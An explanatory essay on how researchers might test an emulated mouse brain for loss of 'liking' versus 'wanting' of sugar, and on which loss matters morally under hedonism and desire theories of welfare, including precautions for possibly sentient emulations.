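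When free chow is available, the emulation presses less but eats as much in total, as rats with reduced dopamine do. However, it might choose chow because pressing is harder in its simulated body than in the real one. The researchers could test this with a lighter lever. Salamone and Correa doubt that the force of each press matters much to rats with reduced dopamine, so if a lighter lever restored the pressing, the simulated body would be the more likely cause.

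The emulation's taste reactions are normal, which is evidence against a large loss of 'liking' for sweetness. But they could be brainstem reflexes that the forebrain no longer influences, as in the decoupling objection to Berridge and Robinson's lesion study. The fifth step tests this possibility. The program gives the mouse a new sweet taste and then sends its brain the signals that nausea would produce. A second copy of the mouse receives the same taste and signals several hours apart, a control that Berridge and Robinson's experiment lacked. If only the first copy learns to gape at the taste, its forebrain is probably still influencing its reactions.

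Software would also allow a more direct test, in which the researchers could copy the trained mouse and cut the connections between forebrain and brainstem in the copy. If the forebrain had been imposing the aversion, the copy should go back to licking its lips.

A failure to learn the aversion could mean either that the forebrain is decoupled or that the synapses that store taste memories cannot change. Success with the new lever would not rule out the second explanation, because the two kinds of learning probably depend on different circuits.

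Finally, the researchers replace the crude dopamine signals with a model of how dopamine is released, spreads, clears and affects each type of receiving neuron. The breakpoint rises to 95, within the living mouse's range. If the emulation also again presses for the better food, and its taste reactions stay the same, faulty dopamine signalling is the best explanation for the original deficit. The emulation would then have had motivational anhedonia without consummatory anhedonia, at least for sweet tastes.

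The higher breakpoint alone would be much weaker evidence, because drugs that raise dopamine can increase pressing in healthy animals too. The researchers should also base the new dopamine model on recordings from living mice. If they instead raised dopamine in the model until the breakpoint reached 118, the match would not show that they had found the fault, because many other changes to the model might have raised the breakpoint as much.

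### Four possible patterns

Other emulations could give different results. This table sets out the four combinations of 'liking' and 'wanting', with causes inferred from lesion and drug experiments in living animals and from the known gaps in brain models:

| 'Liking' | 'Wanting' | Expected results | Likely causes in an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal taste reactions; works normally once hunger, movement and learning are right | If the breakpoint is low: missing hunger signals, a weak body, a stiff lever or no plasticity |
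| Normal | Reduced | Normal taste reactions; chooses easier food or stops seeking food | Missing or weak dopamine signalling, or an accurate copy of an animal with motivational anhedonia |
| Reduced | Normal | Fewer hedonic reactions; keeps working for food | Missing opioid signalling at the hotspots, or a fault in the subthalamic nucleus |
| Reduced | Reduced | Few hedonic reactions, or gaping at sugar; little work for food | A silent ventral pallidum, or separate faults in opioid and dopamine signalling |

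A mouse with a low breakpoint is unlikely to have reduced 'liking' and normal 'wanting', because a mouse with normal 'wanting' by definition still works for food. That combination may also be unstable, because an animal that 'likes' a food less is usually less willing to work for it.

This makes it hard to tell whether a mouse with both losses has one fault or two. Weak signals from the taste receptors could also produce both losses, since the mouse would hardly notice the sugar. The researchers could help settle this by testing a reward that has no taste, such as a running wheel that the emulated mouse unlocks by pressing a lever. If it worked as hard for the wheel as the living mouse had, its 'wanting' system would probably be intact, and they could look for the fault in its taste receptors or in the circuits that produce 'liking' for food.

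## Which loss matters morally

Suppose the tests show that an emulated mouse still 'likes' sugar but hardly 'wants' it. Researchers would know which process had failed, but not how bad the failure was for the mouse. That depends on whether the mouse can be harmed at all and, if it can, on whether a mouse's life goes well because it enjoys things, gets what it wants, or both.

### Moral status and welfare

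A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of someone who kicks a dog with the permission of its owner, who dislikes dogs. The kick harms the dog even though it does not wrong the owner. Welfare is how well a being's life is going for that being. A healthy dog and an injured one have the same moral status, but the injured dog is worse off.

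Tests for anhedonia bear on an emulated mouse's welfare, but they cannot establish that it has moral status, because a program that felt nothing might pass all of them. A bad result doesn't show that the mouse lacks moral status either, since a mouse that enjoyed nothing could still feel pain or fear. Smithies argues in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status* that only beings that can feel positively or negatively about things have moral status. Even on this strict view, anhedonia would not normally remove moral status, because it weakens the capacity for such feelings without abolishing it.

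The losses are easiest to compare if we first assume that the mouse can feel and that its felt pleasure in sugar rises and falls with its 'liking'. Both assumptions are uncertain, even for a living mouse.

### Hedonism

Hedonism holds that a life goes better the more felt pleasure and the less felt displeasure it contains. 'Liking' matters on this view because felt pleasure usually accompanies it, and unfelt 'liking' has no value of its own. 'Wanting' matters only through its effects, such as leading the animal to things it enjoys.

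Suppose a healthy mouse eats 40 sugar pellets a day and gets one unit of pleasure from each. A second mouse has weak 'wanting' and collects only ten pellets, but enjoys each as much as the healthy mouse does. A third collects all 40 but gets only a quarter as much pleasure from each. The second and third mice both get ten units a day instead of 40, so hedonism treats their losses as equal. (These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure pleasure in such units.)

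The two mice need very different remedies, however. Giving the second mouse 30 more pellets would bring it back to 40 units, but giving the third mouse 30 more would bring it to only 17.5. The third mouse would need 160 pellets a day to reach 40 units, and it would be full long before it had eaten them. If it had completely lost its pleasure in sugar, no number of pellets would help.

This calculation leaves out any pleasure in searching. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes the pleasure of having something from the pleasure of anticipating it. If mice enjoy looking for food, a mouse that no longer looks has lost that pleasure too, and delivering the pellets would not restore it. But searching can be unpleasant, especially when it fails, so a hedonist can't assume that more 'wanting' is better.

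### Which desires count

According to desire theories, a being's life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it desires. On these theories, 'wanting' may matter more than 'liking', depending on which desires the theory counts.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, someone desires a thing if they are disposed to try to get it, for whatever reason. In the other sense, they desire it if they are genuinely attracted to it, meaning that they find it appealing and tend to look forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only desires of the second kind are relevant to welfare.

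In one of Heathwood's examples, you crave the last slice of a pizza, but so does your friend, so you say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave it all evening but never regret your choice. In the behavioural sense, you got what you most wanted, so a theory that counted behavioural desires would imply that you had acted in your own interest. Heathwood thinks you obviously gave something up for your friend, because the slice was what attracted you.

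The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off. He does not want music or news and takes no pleasure in turning the radios on; he is simply disposed to do it. Heathwood denies that each radio the man turns on makes his life a little better, and he takes the same view of a perfectly detached chess player that tries to win but would not mind losing.

Progressive-ratio schedules and effort-choice tasks measure something close to behavioural desire, since they record what an animal will do to get a reward. Heathwood notes that economists favour this sense of desire partly because people's choices reveal it, but he points out that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare true. A high breakpoint could come from genuine attraction or from something more like the radio man's disposition to act without attraction.

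'Wanting' does not clearly belong to either category. It is more than a disposition to act, because it involves a pull towards the reward. But an addict can feel this pull without expecting to enjoy the drug, and Heathwood accepts that some addicts feel compelled to take a drug that has no real appeal for them.

He suggests that if you are genuinely attracted to something, you take pleasure in it when you come to believe you have it. A mouse that works hard for sugar but gets no pleasure when it arrives would seem to fail this test, so its 'wanting' would not count as genuine attraction.

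Pleasure in a sensation differs from being pleased about a fact. Smithies borrows an example from Fred Feldman, in which an injured motorcyclist is pleased to have survived although an anaesthetic has removed all sensation. A mouse might likewise be pleased to have got the sugar while finding the taste dull. It is unclear whether mice can be pleased in this way, and the taste reactivity test would not detect it if they were.

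### Does attraction need a positive feeling?

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, proposes that genuine attraction involves a positive affective state, such as an emotion or mood, directed at the thing desired, or at least a disposition to have one. This would explain why attraction can range from excitement to quiet contentment. It also suggests that aversion involves negative affect, and that a life goes badly when it contains the things a being is averse to.

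On this account, sugar is good for a mouse only if the mouse has some positive emotional response to the sugar or to the prospect of it. Pulling a lever to get the sugar is not enough. In a healthy mouse the effort and the emotional response probably occur together, but brain damage, drugs or a faulty emulation might cause one without the other.

Mogensen does not think the positive state has to be conscious, so "positive feeling" slightly overstates his requirement. He cites the hidden-face experiments on thirsty students. He admits it is hard to believe that the students' unfelt reactions affected their welfare, but suggests that the reactions may have been too weak to matter.

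Mogensen takes a stronger case from a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan. Robots on a distant planet have families and make art but, according to our best science, are not conscious. A scientist captures a small one to cut it open, and its mother begs for its life. Kagan thinks cutting it open would be wrong because the robots have preferences that guide their actions. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks the robots' apparent emotions explain why. He notes that corporations such as Samsung also pursue goals, yet we do not feel sympathy for them.

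This example shows that emotion affects our sympathies more than goals do. It is much weaker evidence that unconscious emotion matters, because it is hard to picture a mother pleading desperately without picturing her as conscious. Mogensen acknowledges this problem but thinks it reasonable to give the idea "at least modest credence". If the idea is right, getting sugar could be good for an emulated mouse that 'liked' and 'wanted' it but felt nothing, though a hedonist would disagree.

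Carruthers also connects desire with pleasure, but his reasons come from the science of decision-making. When someone considers an action, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how the person represents that outcome. For Carruthers, a desire is a representation that includes pleasure in this way. Affective states also include an automatic urge to act, but when deciding, the person weighs the pleasure or displeasure (the "valence") rather than the urge.

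If so, 'wanting' that continues without any anticipated pleasure is an urge rather than a full desire. But someone could accept this theory of desire and still think that urges matter morally. Carruthers also allows that pleasure can be unconscious, and gives the example of signals the gut sends to the brain about sugar and fat.

Carruthers and Heathwood disagree about which of pleasure and desire explains the other. Heathwood thinks pleasure can be analysed in terms of desire. Carruthers replies that a person can be pleased to have finished a tedious job without wanting the experience to continue or wanting another such job. The disagreement matters little in the mouse's case, because both would expect a mouse that is genuinely attracted to sugar to take some pleasure in it.

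*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, treats 'wanting' as a goal that the brain's reward systems can create without representing the result as good. The author describes playing solitaire as a break from writing and starting another round after deciding to stop, without enjoying the game or expecting to enjoy winning. A goal like this has no feeling of its own, but failing to reach it can feel bad. (The author dropped the draft after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with work by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge.)

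On this account, 'wanting' would matter mainly when something frustrates it. But calling it a goal leaves out part of Berridge's idea. Incentive salience changes with cues and hunger, while a goal such as finishing a book can guide someone for months. A hungry mouse may also find the smell of sugar attractive, and the word 'goal' does not describe that attraction.

### The case for felt desire

If 'wanting' produces a conscious feeling of attraction, that feeling might matter in its own right. Smithies gives the most developed argument for a similar view, although he is trying to explain which beings have moral status and does not discuss incentive salience.

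He starts from the idea that something can be good for a being only if it connects in some way with what that being desires. He then argues that real desires give a person reasons to act, and that the man with the radios has no reason to turn them on because the man has no tendency to feel attracted to doing so. By contrast, if you feel like doing a handstand, that is a good reason to do one, whether or not you believe handstands are valuable. Children and animals can have reasons of this kind because they can feel attracted to things without having a concept of value.

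Feelings of desire may also differ from feelings of pleasure. Smithies points out that hunger and unrequited love can be unpleasant even though the hungry person sees food, and the lover sees the beloved, in a positive light. He leaves open whether such feelings reduce to pleasure and displeasure. If they don't, an animal that no longer felt drawn to anything would have lost something that hedonism does not count, even if someone gave it every pleasure it used to seek.

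Donald Klein's depressed patients complained of having lost their desire for things they could still enjoy, which offers some support for the view that losing felt desire is bad in itself. But hedonists can explain the complaint too, because the patients were distressed and were missing pleasures they could have had. The patients may also have wanted, on reflection, to be more motivated, and a mouse presumably has no such desire. Their complaints therefore don't show that losing felt desire is bad for an animal that isn't upset about it.

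It is also uncertain whether 'wanting' produces felt desire. Smithies holds that feeling a desire is more than feeling an urge or compulsion, because it involves feeling positively about the thing desired. An addict who feels driven towards a drug but sees nothing good in it may have only the urge. Felt desire could therefore have some moral weight of its own even if not every increase in 'wanting' is good for the animal.

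### Conscious beings without affect

The disagreement about moral status is sharpest for beings that are conscious but have no pleasure, pain or emotion. The philosopher David Chalmers calls them Vulcans, after the species in *Star Trek*. They can still think, perceive and pursue goals such as advancing science.

Chalmers, as Smithies quotes him, thinks it would be "monstrous" to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and wrong to kill a whole planet of them to save one ordinary human. He concludes that any conscious being has moral status, with or without affect. He does not extend this to philosophical zombies, which function like us but have no experience.

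Smithies replies that destroying a rainforest or a great painting for one's own convenience would also be monstrous, though neither has any welfare. This shows that an act can be very wrong without harming its target. But it doesn't fully explain Chalmers's intuition, because killing a Vulcan, unlike burning a painting, seems to wrong the target itself.

Smithies's other arguments are stronger. Zombies can pursue goals just as Vulcans do, so if zombies have no moral status, having goals can't be what gives it to Vulcans. Consciousness would have to be good for Vulcans in itself. Smithies imagines the Blob, a creature that lies on the seabed and has sensations and thoughts but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. It is hard to see what could be good or bad for a Blob. He also borrows Andrew Lee's example of a creature whose only experience is a mild pain. If being conscious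 were good in itself to any significant degree, it could outweigh the pain and make this creature's life good overall, which seems wrong.

Chalmers could answer that consciousness and goals matter in combination, so that a Vulcan has a welfare but a Blob and a zombie do not. This would be reasonable, but it needs an explanation of why adding indifferent awareness to an idle disposition should produce a welfare. Mogensen suggests another option, that Vulcans deserve some kind of respect even if nothing can benefit or harm them.

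An anhedonic mouse is very unlikely to be a Vulcan, a being that lacks pain, fear and every kind of pleasure. The reward tests cover only a small part of that range. Researchers who found that a mouse took no pleasure in sugar would still have to treat it as capable of suffering.

### Missing pleasure and present distress

A mouse can lack pleasure without feeling bad. If its hedonic reactions to sugar have fallen to zero, it may be miserable, or it may be indifferent to sugar and otherwise comfortable. Gaping is evidence that it dislikes a particular taste, but not that it is distressed during the rest of the day. A low breakpoint is even weaker evidence of distress, because a contented mouse might also stop pressing the lever early.

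Researchers therefore need separate evidence of distress. Mogensen describes one approach, used with fruit flies. Experimenters repeatedly passed a shadow overhead, like that of a predator, and the flies moved and hopped more with each pass. They took tens of seconds to calm down after the shadow was gone, and the number of passes affected whether hungry flies would stay at a patch of food or return to it. In another study, diazepam made flies more willing to explore open spaces that they usually avoid. These responses are evidence about a negative state that sugar tests would miss, though they don't prove that flies feel fear.

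It also matters whether an animal has stopped seeking or is still seeking and failing. When a lever no longer works, a mouse with very little 'wanting' may sit quietly beside it, while one with strong 'wanting' may keep returning to it and grow increasingly frustrated. The second mouse may well be worse off, even though it has the higher motivation score.

A mouse that makes no effort to eat could be worse off than it looks, because it may still feel hungry. Mice that cannot make dopamine starve even with food beside them, and nobody knows how hungry they feel. If they feel hungry, that may be much worse for them than going without the taste of sugar. An emulated mouse could stay in this state far longer than a living one, because its simulated body need not die of starvation. The people running the emulation should therefore check its hunger signals even if it makes no effort to eat.

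Gygax (2017), in *Wanting, liking and welfare*, argues that reaching immediate goals matters more for an animal's welfare than avoiding negative stimuli. On this view, keeping a mouse free of pain is not enough if it has nothing to find, build or explore. This usefully challenges the idea that a quiet animal must be doing well. But it is harder to accept as a general ranking, because a mouse in severe pain might gain very little from reaching its other goals.

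Gygax's argument also gives less support to 'wanting' than it first seems to. It is based on how animals adjust their behaviour to how much they like or dislike the results, so goals may matter largely because reaching them is enjoyable. A mouse that has lost its 'liking' could reach all its goals and gain little. Losing 'wanting' may leave a mouse with few goals to reach, and it is unclear whether that counts as a failure. Gygax also regards motivation as mostly or even entirely affective. This is hard to reconcile with rats that still show 'liking' reactions to sugar but do nothing to get it, unless motivation is a kind of affect that can fail separately.

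### The four cases

This table applies the main views to a mouse's interest in sugar. It sets aside distress that has other causes.

| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory counting whatever the mouse pursues | Desire theory counting only genuine attraction | Felt desire also matters in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'Wanting' lost, 'liking' intact | Misses pleasures, but others can supply most of them | Has fewer desires to satisfy or frustrate | Still benefits from sugar that it receives and enjoys | Suffers a further loss that free sugar does not repair |
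| 'Liking' lost, 'wanting' intact | Gets no pleasure from sugar, however much it has | Loses nothing if it gets the sugar | Probably gains little from sugar | May still gain something if sugar feels attractive |
| Both lost | Gets no pleasure from sugar, but little frustration | Has few desires to satisfy or frustrate | Gains little from sugar | Loses both the pleasure and the attraction |
| 'Wanting' raised, 'liking' unchanged | Better off if sugar is plentiful, perhaps worse off if it is scarce | Better off if it gets more of what it pursues | Better off only if it enjoys the extra sugar | May gain more from success and lose more from frustration |

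In the first case, the mouse does nothing to get sugar but enjoys it once it has it. On Heathwood's account, pleasure in something involves being attracted to it at the time, so someone who puts sugar in the mouse's mouth gives it something it desires at that moment, even if it did not desire it a minute earlier. The verdict in the table therefore does not depend on whether a mouse can be attracted to sugar without being motivated to get it. Heathwood is unsure whether attraction without any motivation is possible, but he mentions Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers" thought experiment, which suggests that it is.

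The views differ most clearly on the second case. A theory that counts all pursuit implies that this mouse is doing well as long as it gets its pellets. This is hard to believe of an animal that works all day for something it does not enjoy, unless it benefits in another way, such as by relieving its hunger. Mogensen's view allows for an exception, because the mouse might still feel a positive emotion about getting food even if it no longer enjoys the taste. Carruthers's account suggests that the mouse's desire for sugar should fade if the mouse no longer expects any pleasure from it, leaving at most an urge.

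When both liking and wanting fail, a hedonist may judge the mouse slightly better off than when only liking fails, because it no longer spends its time working for rewards it doesn't enjoy. Someone who gives weight to felt desire may judge it worse off. No reward test could settle this disagreement, because it is about how to value the wanting that remains when only liking is lost.

The fourth case resembles an example by Derek Parfit, which Heathwood discusses. Parfit imagines giving you an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful unless you go without for an hour, when it becomes painful, and you always have a supply. If every satisfied desire made a life better, Parfit would do you a favour by addicting you. On the same assumption, programmers could raise an emulated mouse's 'wanting', give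 it a pellet every second and claim to have created an excellent life.

Heathwood avoids this conclusion if the addict takes the drug without enthusiasm. If the drug genuinely appeals to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits, and compares the case to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that has no bad side effects. Mice with excess dopamine are somewhere between these cases. Their 'liking' is normal, so they may get some extra pleasure from eating more, but they may also suffer more when they can't find anything sweet.

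For an animal in someone's care, losing 'liking' is probably worse than losing 'wanting', because the carer can bring it food but can't make it enjoy the food. Losing 'wanting' could easily be worse for an animal that has to feed itself, since it may starve while still able to enjoy food. Hedonism and the attraction theory both support these judgements. The theory that counts all pursuit does not, but its implications for the radio man and Parfit's addict are good reasons to doubt it.

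### Acting without knowing whether the mouse feels

Nobody knows whether an accurate emulation would feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat virtual animals. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that researchers should assume an emulation could have whatever mental properties its original had, and treat it accordingly. They would therefore treat an emulated mouse as if it might feel pain, without claiming that it does.

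The principle would affect the tests themselves. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project in the United Kingdom that experiments on living vertebrates needs a licence. By analogy, researchers would need a good reason to keep an emulated mouse hungry for a progressive-ratio schedule, make it feel sick to test a learned aversion, or cut the connections between its forebrain and brainstem. It would make sense to start with mild tests, such as infusing sucrose, and to induce nausea only if the result could change how researchers treat the mouse.

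Copies make the analogy harder to apply. If researchers run the nausea test on ten identical copies, they may have made ten mice sick. BioEdge raises the question of whether an emulated animal is dead if someone deletes it while an identical copy survives. Living mice have no close parallel to this, so it is unclear how to apply the principle.

Others doubt that emulations would be conscious at all. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. Software that reproduced only the neurons' functions might then feel nothing. Mogensen points out that several theories of emotion give a central role to the brain's monitoring of the body, so an emulated mouse with a crude simulated body might lack emotions even if its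 brain model were good. He suspects, however, that these theories may describe how emotions arise in living things but be too narrow to cover software.

These doubts make it less likely that the mouse can be harmed, but do not rule it out. Many precautions, such as supplying food and avoiding unnecessary nausea, would require few resources, so even a small chance that the mouse feels justifies them. Precautions that require many resources are harder to defend. Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge, worries that faulty human emulations could become "patients" that need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

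A more practical problem with the analogy is that a faulty emulation may differ from its original in the ways that matter. The living mouse may have enjoyed sugar and felt well, while its emulation enjoys nothing or is constantly hungry. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed early scans of human brains might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". The same reasoning applies to mice if they can suffer. The original mouse is a reasonable guide to whether its emulation might have moral status, but the emulation's keepers have to assess its welfare from its own behaviour and internal signals.

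If the mouse has lost only its 'wanting', researchers can supply rewards directly. This could work well for sugar, though they should give it according to the mouse's hunger rather than constantly, because full animals react less positively to sweet tastes. They can't supply play and exploration this way, because the mouse has to take part, and a mouse that doesn't start to play may get nothing from a companion or a larger cage. Free sugar also would not restore any pleasure the mouse took in searching for food, or any value that feeling desire has in itself.

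It would also leave the mouse more dependent on its keepers. Chomanski adapts a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis, under which a being is extremely vulnerable if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from one other agent, who is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse is already vulnerable, since anyone with access to the computer can alter or erase it. A mouse that never goes to its food also depends on someone to deliver every meal. An automatic feeder would help only while someone kept it running.

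Repairing the mouse's 'wanting' would therefore usually be better than feeding it by hand, provided the mouse could then get what it sought. If the mouse had also lost its 'liking', it would be safer to restore that first and supply the sugar by tube until the mouse could seek it for itself. Restoring dopamine signalling first could produce a mouse that pressed a lever all day for sugar it did not enjoy. Its keepers might think they had cured it, because its breakpoint would look healthy.
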